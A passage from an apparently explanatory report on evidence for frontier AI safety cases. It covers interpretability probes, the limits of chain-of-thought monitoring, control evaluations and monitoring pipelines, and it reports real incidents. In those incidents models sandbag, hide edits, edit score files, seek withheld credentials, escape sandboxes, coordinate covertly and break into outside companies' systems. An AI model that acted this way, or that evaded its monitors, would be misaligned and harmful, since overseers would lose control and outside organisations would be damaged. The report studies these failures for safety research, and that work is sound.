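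This result is somewhat reassuring, because if Mythos Preview had avoided deception only because it recognised the tests, suppressing that recognition should have produced more deception. But the result would look the same if the suppression had missed whatever the model used to recognise a test. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that realism steering would reliably detect misbehaviour that depends on the model believing a situation is real. It cites Hua and colleagues (2025) as some support for the general method, but nobody had shown that this support extends to Anthropic's own settings. The company also did not use steering in its most realistic audits, in which the model worked with real tools. Its main protection against evaluation awareness is trial use inside the company, and it relies on steering for extreme or adversarial situations that ordinary work rarely produces.

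Researchers could get the missing evidence by training a model to misbehave only when it classifies a situation as real, then checking whether steering exposes the misbehavior. A 2024 sketch of a safety case from Anthropic describes a stronger form of this test. Evaluators would give the model each task twice, once with a statement that it is a test and once with a statement that it is unmonitored real use. Both times, they would strengthen the model's internal representation of truth so that the model accepted the statement. A model that sandbags should score higher when the task is presented as real use.

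### Looking for hidden goals

Auditors who suppress a concept start with a suspicion about it. They can also use the Jacobian lens without a particular concept in mind, by reading the ranked words as a model makes a decision. Gurnee and colleagues did this with cases from audits of Anthropic's models.

| Model and situation | What the model did | Some of the words the lens showed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, in the blackmail honeypot | Declined, usually after calling it a test | fake, fictional |
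| Opus 4.5, given invented search results by an auditor | Left the results out of its answer | fake, injection, fraud |
| Opus 4.6, looking for a software bug | Found none, then inserted a bug to report | panic, fake |
| Opus 4.6, asked to improve a system's performance score | Edited the score file | manipulation, realistic |
| Opus 4.6, given a wrong result by a tool | Substituted the right value without saying so | hiding, secret |

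The second case shows the value of the method. The lens suggests that Opus 4.5 took the search results for a prompt injection. From the answer alone, an auditor might have thought that the model had overlooked the results or was concealing them for its own reasons.

The cases also show that the word lists need a lot of interpretation. "Fake" refers to the model's surroundings in the first case, to somebody else's text in the second and to the model's own work in the third. An alarm triggered by "fake" would not distinguish a model that spots a fraud from one that commits it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens identifies concepts without showing how the model combines them. It also works best for concepts with a one-token name, and some of its lists make no sense to people.

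They then tried the lens on two models with known faults. One was the model from the blind audits, whose hidden objective is to exploit errors in reward models. Even when they asked this model for 17 times 23, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at some layers. It showed neither word in a version without the objective. An older method, the logit lens, found neither word in the faulty model.

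The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and had then begun to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. Further safety training made it behave well in chat but not when it worked as a coding agent. On ordinary coding requests, including one for a routine that checks credit card numbers, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" just as the model began to answer. These words appeared even after the safety training, so the lens detected a fault that a chat test would have missed. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of the fault.

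These results are promising, but they share a weakness with the blind audits, because developers had trained both models on documents about the faults in question. In the cheating model, the suspicious words appeared right after training on those documents, before the model had practised cheating. The lens may therefore have been detecting the documents as much as the disposition they produced, and a fault that arose naturally might not produce such words. The researchers also knew the fault when they chose which words to count, which an auditor facing an unknown fault would not.

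The lens might not detect a thoroughly learned habit at all. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that the internal representations the lens reads play no part in most of what a model does, such as recalling simple facts or speaking fluently. The model needs them for more complex reasoning. A scheme that requires fresh planning should therefore be easier to see than misbehaviour that training has made automatic. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these representations is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must pass through them.

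### Written reasoning as a partial view

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* falls between evidence from a model's behavior and evidence from its internals. It often records steps that the model relied on, but it is still output, and a model could learn to shape it.

Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete. But it argues that if a subject never comes up in Mythos Preview's written reasoning, the model probably isn't reasoning about it in any elaborate way. A model can do only so much in one pass through its layers, so long chains of reasoning have to go through the text. As evidence, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so the exact wording contained no useful hidden information. But Anthropic concedes that some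 harmful tasks, such as subtle sandbagging, may need little step-by-step reasoning.

To deliberately keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, a model would need some control over what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reports a test of this control in 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it in lowercase or avoid certain words. The models complied in 0.1% to about 15.4% of cases. According to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, DeepSeek R1 scored lowest and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the higher scorers. Models often noticed that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. Telling them that their reasoning was being monitored raised the scores only slightly.

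OpenAI took this as good news for anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning. It also cautioned that following an instruction about style is only a proxy for hiding a bad intention, and that nobody knew why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

These rates soon rose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares how often three OpenAI models followed instructions about their reasoning, in reasoning of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens). GPT-5.5 did so in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for an official's name. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it then gave the right answer.

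OpenAI was still looking for the cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning. In the March study, a small open model had become much worse at controlling its reasoning as reinforcement learning went on, whereas Astra became better at it. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI is quite confident that this design does not explain the greater control. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

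Astra's reasoning was also less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's when nobody asked it to hide anything. OpenAI had a second model read the reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done. The second model did worse than it had with Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. Much of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at length. The gap remained in some tests because OpenAI had changed the task in a way that influenced Astra's answer, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

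OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that the results show the need for auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning. When told to underperform on tests, Astra could do so undetected, even by monitors built to catch sandbagging. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It also found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, doubts that monitoring written reasoning will still work in a year.

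The loss affects alignment tests as well as monitoring, because evaluators use written reasoning to tell whether a model noticed a test. OpenAI replayed some 54,000 of its own past coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. To check whether evaluation awareness explained the difference, OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. This check can only exclude tasks where a model writes down its awareness, so it is less convincing for a model that writes less and has more control over what it writes.

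Developers can also spoil this evidence by accident. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still act on them. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but a technical error gave the reward code access to the written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the model's ability to keep secrets was affected to some extent.

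The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6, so comparing Mythos Preview with that model cannot isolate the error's effect. In one test, models had to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When they reasoned at length, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The error may have contributed to that rise, or Mythos Preview may be more capable.

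### How often do these methods miss?

None of these studies gives a miss rate for a goal that arose on its own. Results for the Jacobian lens come from two models with planted faults and a handful of audit cases. In the Opus 4.6 cases, the misconduct was already visible in the model's actions, so these cases cannot show how often the lens would catch something nobody had noticed. Realism steering has no measured miss rate on Anthropic's own audits, even for planted faults.

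Anthropic's 2024 sketch shows what a standard based on understanding a model's internals might require. A hypothetical developer identifies internal features linked to deception and harmful plans, monitors them during use, and ends any session in which the most worrying ones become active. To validate the monitoring, it runs the procedure on three deliberately misaligned models without using knowledge of how they were trained. The features must become active whenever those models misbehave and stay inactive in harmless situations. In one version, switching them off must also prevent the harm, which would show that they help to cause it. Anthropic presented this as a hypothetical built on optimistic results, and thought that none of its sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

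Even three detections in three models would put the 95% lower bound on the detection rate at only about 37%, assuming the models are independent samples of the faults that matter. At that rate, a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 5% to about 3.2%.

Internal evidence could still add a lot to a weak behavioural test, because the two may fail for different reasons. If an audit and an internal method each catch half of all hidden goals and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%, and a clean result from both lowers the 5% to about 1.3%. A second behavioural audit would probably add less, because it would be more likely to miss the same goals as the first. Realism steering may also add less than a separate method, because it reuses the audit's scenarios and can't reveal a fault that they never trigger.

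Developers could record an internal monitor's readings during real use and begin to measure how often it misses faults that nobody planted. Suppose other methods, such as user complaints or reviews of the model's actions, turn up 40 cases of serious misconduct, and the monitor had flagged 20 of them at the time. Its detection rate for that kind of misconduct would be roughly 50%. This estimate would be too high if the monitor and the other methods tended to catch the same obvious cases, and it would be little evidence of whether the monitor could detect a goal that had never led to visible misconduct.

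A regulator would also need fresh measurements for each new model. Gurnee and colleagues told a Claude model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence, and in nearly every trial the concept still appeared among the lens's top five words. That suggests the model had little control over what the lens could read, at least with those prompts. But the March study had found a similar lack of control over written reasoning, and six months later that weakness had largely disappeared in Astra.

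The internal measurements would also have to stay out of training, or the model might learn to satisfy them. The 2024 sketch makes this a condition, and later research shows why it needs care. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. Its honesty improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the lens. On one test of honesty, suppressing those concepts undid almost all of the improvement, which shows that the improvement there depended largely on them. But after such training, finding "honestly" in the model's internal state is weaker evidence of good character, because the training was designed to put such concepts there. An outside auditor would therefore need the training records as well as access to the model's internals. The 8% error shows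 that the auditor would have to check those records rather than rely on a developer's policy of keeping measurement and training separate.

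## Tests of safeguards against a model that tries to defeat them

Even good evidence from inside a model leaves some doubt about its goals. In a control evaluation, evaluators assume the model is hostile instead of trying to settle that doubt, and they test whether the safeguards around it would still prevent serious harm.

### How the test works

Balesni and colleagues describe a contest between two teams, overseen by a judge. The blue team sets out its safeguards and argues that they would work. The red team names something that could still go wrong and proposes an attack and tests to demonstrate it. After hearing the blue team's objections, the judge decides whether the failure would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case, whether the tests would reveal it, and whether the attack is fair. For the hypothetical invoice agent, a fair attack could use the company's code and internal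 chat, which the agent can read in its real job, but not open internet access.

If the attack works, the blue team has to improve the safeguards, and a new round begins. The contest ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept. It can reopen after the system is released, and the judge can then pause or restrict the system's use. Balesni and colleagues cautioned that nobody had tested this process extensively in practice.

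The test measures how the model and its safeguards perform together, but it doesn't measure the model's goals. Suppose a company has two equally skilled agents, one loyal and one scheming. The red team instructs and trains both to attack, so both should get the same score, and the scheming agent gains nothing by pretending to be loyal.

The result also depends on what the company does when it catches an attack. In the hypothetical case, each attack has about a 0.75% chance of success. If the company shuts the agent down the first time it catches an attack, an agent that keeps attacking has only a slightly higher chance than that of ever succeeding. If the company repairs the damage and lets the agent continue, a hundred attacks give it about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. A safety case based on control therefore has to cover how the company responds to attacks as well as how it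 detects them. Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model or find an effective fix.

### Is this more than an inability argument?

Critics of capability tests wanted developers to produce positive evidence of safety. A control evaluation provides some, because the developer has to build safeguards and show that they work. If the safeguards fail, the developer can improve them and test again, whereas a developer whose model shows a dangerous capability can no longer argue that the model lacks it. A control evaluation also produces a number for a particular use of the model, which an outside team could try to reproduce.

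The claim is still one of inability, though, as Balesni and colleagues say, so it stops holding as models become more capable. In the hypothetical case, half of the unnoticed attacks fail because the agent makes mistakes. A successor that made no such mistakes would succeed 1.5% of the time against the same safeguards. If it also evaded the monitor and the human reviewers twice as often, it would succeed about 3% of the time, four times the certified rate. The company would have to repeat the evaluation for each new model.

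A control evaluation can therefore support a certificate for one model in one setting. The argument is that if the model rarely defeats the safeguards in the test, the chance of harm in use is low, and each step of that argument holds only under a certain condition.

| Step in the argument | Condition it needs |
|---|---|
| The red team's attacks rarely succeeded, so the model's own would rarely succeed | The red team is at least as able as the model |
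| The model showed its full ability when the red team used it as the attacker | The model did not sandbag |
| Safeguards that held in the test will hold in use | The safeguards in use match those in the test, and nobody can steal the model and run it without them |
| An attack that somebody detects does no lasting harm | People or software can respond in time |

The last condition follows from Balesni and colleagues' requirement that the tests be good proxies for real routes to harm, though they do not list it separately. They also require the developer to have identified every unacceptable outcome.

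### A red team at least as able as the model

The red team has some advantages over the model. It can learn from failed attacks, whereas a deployed model's first failure would probably expose it. It can also read the company's security procedures, use tools that the model lacks, and get help from weaker AI systems that the company trusts. But Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a red team is more capable than the model, and they are unsure whether it could be if the model were sufficiently capable.

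Red-teamers who want a model released have a reason not to look too hard for flaws, because finding one delays the release. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying them more for finding more serious flaws, choosing people without shares in the company, and bringing in outsiders. They suggest that blue-team members, by contrast, could hold shares and earn bonuses that depend on how few incidents occur over the following years.

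For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a staff member of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking its automated monitoring. The tester found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The best strategy that a person devised got past the monitor almost every time.

On a strict reading, the control argument fails because the safeguards did not withstand the red team's best attack. Anthropic replies that Mythos Preview is a weaker attacker than the red team. The model does not know about the weaknesses, did not name them when asked to guess, and gets no feedback to learn from. The monitor also caught attacks written by AI models in 14 of 15 categories. This is reasonable evidence about Mythos Preview, but it depends on the model's ignorance of the weaknesses as well as its limited skill. A successor could learn about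 them without being any more capable, for example if its training data included a description of them.

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards rely significantly on "security by obscurity". This makes certification difficult, because outsiders need to check whether the safeguards work, but publishing the evidence would weaken them. Anthropic removed the sensitive details from the public version of its report and planned to show them to some external reviewers. A regulator would need similar confidential access.

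### When the model plays the attacker

Red teams increasingly need AI models to devise attacks, because people may not think of everything a model could do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the live internet from inside its research systems, or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. If those models hold back, the containment will look stronger than it is. Kovacs has already reported that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on red-teaming tasks.

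A scheming model that cannot gain by faking goodwill may gain by faking incompetence. Evaluators can counter this better than they can counter faking in a propensity evaluation, because they can train the model to attack without spoiling what they are trying to measure. Balesni and colleagues also suggest monitoring the model for signs that it intends to underperform, and testing a series of models at regular steps in general ability so that an unexpected drop in performance stands out.

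Anthropic used both kinds of evidence for Mythos Preview. On tests of carrying out a secret side task, scores followed a plausible upward trend across model generations, and Anthropic doubted that the model could have faked a score to fit it. To Anthropic's surprise, the older Claude Opus 4.6 did better on two other tests of covert ability. Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely there too, because it saw no reasoning about sandbagging in the transcripts. In a separate test of AI research skills, however, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good solutions to choose from and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

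Anthropic believes that training an attacker model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning would make the model unrealistically good at keeping secrets. The company suggests instead training a copy of the model to have a hidden goal, then measuring how well the copy keeps that goal secret in ordinary work.

### Safeguards in the test and in use

A control evaluation tests the safeguards as they are on the day of the test, but human reviewers become less vigilant after months without an incident, and engineers change the software. Balesni and colleagues recommend running simulated attacks regularly to keep reviewers alert, and using several layers of defence so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system. Layers help less if the same attack can defeat more than one of them, so evaluators need to test them together.

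Anthropic monitors Mythos Preview in stages. First, AI models read records of its work and flag anything suspicious, about 1% of ordinary traffic. A second stage discards about 95% of one monitor's flags, and researchers review roughly 50 of the remaining cases a week. Anthropic tested the first stage on many kinds of misconduct, and detection rates were usually high. It tested the second stage by mixing five transcripts from a red-team exercise into a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. By the calculation used for the audits, this result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 34%.

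Anthropic also regularly changes the filters in the second stage without measuring the effect on detection, and it did not test the whole chain on transcripts written to evade it. The monitoring covers most, but not all, of the company's use of agents. For the most autonomous work, Anthropic adds either a sandbox or software that blocks risky actions. It has tested neither against the six routes to damage in its report, and thinks Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these two safeguards. So nobody has measured how often attacks on the complete system succeed, which is the figure the hypothetical company puts in its safety case.

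Such a figure would be irrelevant if someone stole the model's weights, because the thief could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic designed its protection of the weights to stop most non-state attackers, but does not claim that it would stop states or sophisticated insiders.

### Catching harm in time

Most of this monitoring happens after the model has acted. That can be enough if the harm needs many actions and people can undo them. Suppose a plan takes 50 acts of sabotage and a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each one. If the misses are independent, the monitor has about a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. If the harm takes a single irreversible act, the same monitor has only a 10% chance of catching it, and by then the harm can't be undone. Anthropic therefore calls monitoring after the fact unsuitable for unrecoverable actions.

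Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again. Its calculation assumes that the model takes each of many good opportunities to attack with the same small probability, chosen to make exactly one attack as likely as possible. The chance of exactly one attack is then about 37%, so the model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice. But the chance of no attack is also about 37%, which means that about 58% of the models that do attack would attack only once. The calculation alone therefore does not support the claim. Tests in which Mythos Preview failed to hold its actions to a chosen low rate under realistic conditions support it better.

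Anthropic grades each safeguard by how much it adds to the company's confidence that a given route poses no major risk.

| Route to damage | Monitoring | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, subtle underperformance on safety research | Weak | Human checks on the model's work: moderate |
| A few well-chosen acts that mislead safety research | Moderate | Human checks on the model's work: weak |
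| Hidden flaws in code that later models could exploit | Moderate | Other security measures: moderate |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Weak, including data review | Better safeguards expected in future: weak |
| Escape from the company's computers | Weak | Security of the weights and blocking measures: weak; limited damage an escaped model could do: moderate |
| A lasting, unmonitored copy running inside the company | Weak | Monitoring of computing use: weak |

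Anthropic rates no safeguard above "moderate", and it gives monitoring that rating on only two routes. On both, it expects that catching even a small share of attempts would prevent major harm, because staff would then look for similar ones. Subtle underperformance also takes many actions, but each can look like an honest mistake, so a monitor may have nothing to detect. A single unmonitored copy of the model could have serious consequences. The ratings are judgements, and Anthropic gives no probabilities for a regulator to compare with a threshold.

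In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the records through its expanded monitoring, which would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring in response to that incident, so the replay was not a held-out test.

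A training run in September provided a fairer test. When a model reached the live internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a control OpenAI has since built that halts research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay therefore comes before the order. Eighteen minutes may be soon enough to stop a model from copying out its weights over a slow network, since two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. Eighteen minutes would be too late to stop a model from deleting a database.

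### Tests that OpenAI lists only as examples

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 policy on severe risks, describes several tests that match these conditions. Red-teamers could train an agent to be as adversarial as they like, or play the agent themselves, and check that monitors detect its harmful actions with "a high recall rate". Experiments could show whether people with relevant expertise understand the monitor's alerts and act on them before significant harm occurs. In "canary evaluations", the model would try to get past simpler versions of the real security controls. If the model isn't sandbagging, its first successes would show the developer that the safety margin is shrinking while the real controls still hold.

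OpenAI presents all of these as possible examples, not as a definitive checklist, and does not say how high a recall rate must be. Control is also optional, because a developer can address each route to harm with "one or more" of five claims, two of which are that the model has good values and that it follows instructions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that some of the proposed tests for misalignment are poor and that an unspecified subset of the claims would be enough. Under OpenAI's wording, a company could in principle skip the control evaluation and rely on evidence of alignment, which a scheming model can fake.

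OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the level it calls Critical. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, and the computing overhead of the new monitoring was about 20%. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that it depended heavily on security and sandboxing during research.

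Vague commitments are common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the policies of twelve companies and found their measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with most companies describing open research directions instead. The review covered only written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. But an outsider cannot tell when safeguards have fallen short unless the policy states the detection rate and response time they must achieve.

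## What real use revealed after the tests

Developers can measure a detection rate only for the kinds of misconduct they thought to test. They often learn about other kinds when a model does real work. Records of that work are a separate kind of evidence about its tendencies, because the tasks are unstaged, longer and messier than those evaluators write.

In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls data from monitored use inside the company inherently immune to evaluation awareness. That is a little too strong, since a model that knows its developer reads its work can behave well for that reason. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic takes this possibility seriously in a later risk report. If models understand their oversight better than researchers believe, the company can be less confident that they won't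 exploit gaps in it. A model can also mistake the real world for a test, as some of Anthropic's models did in 2026.

Staff also give a model less varied and less hostile work than an auditor would, so a fault that appears only in strange situations may never show up. Monitoring also covers some kinds of work far more than others. One of Anthropic's monitors samples a quarter of the exchanges in which agents running in the company's most common software take an action, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which the model uses tools. A bad action in that other traffic has about a 1 in 500 chance of reaching this monitor, unless another monitor flags it first. Even a flagged incident may not reach a researcher. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, and the first stage of monitoring flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't pass them on.

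Evidence from use also arrives late, because the developer has to rely on the model before it can collect any.

### Mythos Preview at work inside Anthropic

The system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model, describes a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all involved early versions. One early version posted internal technical work on a public website against the wishes of the employee who had requested the work. When a researcher asked another early version to end a single evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations that colleagues were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Several times, the model looked for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and sometimes found them.

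In rare cases, early versions also hid what they had done. One accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. It didn't disclose this, worked on the question independently, and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. Another kept its unauthorised edits out of a file's change history. Anthropic found that internal features linked to concealment were active during these episodes, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous.

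One of the incidents in the card came from a behavioural test rather than real work. A simulated user told the model to escape a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit on several public websites without being asked.

After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the models had been trying to finish their assigned tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card, adds that the monitors found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. They did find attempts to get around restrictions, but none were subtle. We would expect this if the model had no strategy, but also if the monitors caught only the clumsy attempts.

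Anthropic had tried to find such problems before staff began using the model as an agent. It had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as test results during training seemed good enough. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour testing window. During that window, only a small group had access, and the model could not work in agentic tools such as the company's coding program, Claude Code. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They audited the model with and without suppressing its awareness of being tested, looked for sandbagging, replayed a week of real requests to the company's coding agents, and pressed the model to steal its own weights.

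The model refused to steal the weights. The team found that it was better than its predecessor at secret side tasks, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not completed or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. But they found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this review an important detail that others have overlooked.

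Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed these problems. The AI model that conducts its audits cannot easily fake very long records of work, and the worst behaviour appeared in long sessions on networked computers. Limiting access to a small group also limited the variety of tasks, and a one-day deadline drew attention to the most blatant failures.

The behaviour was also rare enough to escape much larger tests. Anthropic's monitors found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. The full alignment assessment, which went far beyond the 24-hour window, produced tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts. If cover-ups occurred once in a million transcripts in tests as well as in use, 100,000 test transcripts would have about a 10% chance of including one. Evaluators would need about three million for a 95% chance. They can improve these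 odds by staging situations that tempt the model to cover something up, but they can only stage situations they have thought of. The true rate in use may also be higher than the measured rate, because monitors would miss successful cover-ups.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview's tendencies may nevertheless have been accurate. All the versions Anthropic had used appeared to pose less risk than Claude Opus 4.6 in every assessment that isolated the model's choices. The company attributes the added danger to the model's greater ability and the new uses it made possible, since staff gave the model more access and supervised it less. Suppose a new model oversteps half as often per task as the old one, but staff give it ten times as many tasks in which overstepping could do serious damage. Serious incidents would then be five times as common. A certificate that states a rate of misbehaviour would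 therefore also have to limit how much people use the model, and for what.

Anthropic says it did not know how much risk these early versions posed when it first let staff use them, and calls this kind of surprise "a concerning precedent". It changed the training in response and found no clear cover-ups in the final version. Small trials with outside partners turned up no serious incidents either. The company still urged customers not to use the model where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse.

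### The break-ins disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computers during cybersecurity evaluations. This was not ordinary use, but nobody had staged what the models found outside the test environment.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running on this model were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. They ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, in a sandbox the company had tested and validated. OpenAI meant them to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, then looked for solutions in other companies' systems.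 During the incident, 93% of the problems they discussed on their message board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

Most of these agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this. The agents' behavior looks much more like a fixation on passing the test than a hidden plan. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, came to a similar view. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

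The agents behaved differently from one another. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, but continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join. An evaluator who watched only one of these agents could have formed a very good or a very bad impression, depending on which one it was.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw such messages and some unauthorised internet access. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared software service. Security staff repaired it and closed a weakness, but the people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging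 Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model, it found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent as training went on. This evidence existed before the attack, but it might not have stood out. OpenAI had improved its monitor with the benefit of hindsight, and the value of such a warning depends on how often similar increases appear in training runs that cause no trouble. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier weeks when OpenAI missed the warnings.

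OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

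The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. It eventually recognised each time that the company's system was real, but did not stop for that reason. In two runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems.
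- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, later concluded without prompting that the target was real, and stopped.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents. The six runs are about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, but this isn't how often the models would attack a real system if they reached one. To estimate that, Anthropic would also have to count the runs in which a model reached a real system and left it alone.

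| Developer | Claim or assumption before the incidents | What it concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The sandbox would keep agents off the internet | Safeguards | Contradicted |
| OpenAI | Agents would keep to their own tasks and work separately | Tendencies and set-up | Contradicted |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of written reasoning catches serious misconduct | Safeguards | Not contradicted, because it was not running on these evaluations |
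| Anthropic | The test machines had no internet access | Set-up | Contradicted |
| Anthropic | The safeguards on released models block such attacks | Safeguards | Not contradicted, because they were switched off |
| Both | The models were not pursuing a hidden goal | Tendencies | Not contradicted |

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The faulty set-up explains how the models reached real systems and why they at first took those systems for part of the exercise, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic itself says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

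A safety case can describe a weak safeguard accurately and still leave out a harm that results from it. In its April report, the company had already acknowledged that its sandboxes might sometimes be misconfigured and that its main monitoring did not cover most evaluations. But none of the six routes to damage in the report was an attack on outsiders during a test.

Since the attack, OpenAI has tested how much its public safeguards would have helped. In an evaluation based on ExploitGym, a model tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when it ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. This supports certifying a model for a stated use, since the same model was far safer in one setting than in another. But OpenAI designed the evaluation around an attack it had already seen, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of attack.

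### How OpenAI combines tests with observation

In December 2026, OpenAI described how it tries to measure alignment even though it can't test a model in every situation the model might face. It combines fixed tests, observation of training and real use, and AI agents that search for failures.

When OpenAI identifies a failure, it often builds a fixed set of tasks to check whether later models repeat it. The tests for GPT-6.2 include checks for agents carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. Because the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can compare one model with the next. But later models may detect that the tasks are artificial even if earlier models did not, and OpenAI's November comparison had already shown that models can behave differently in tests and in production. The company is still extending these tests to longer interactions and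 more realistic research work.

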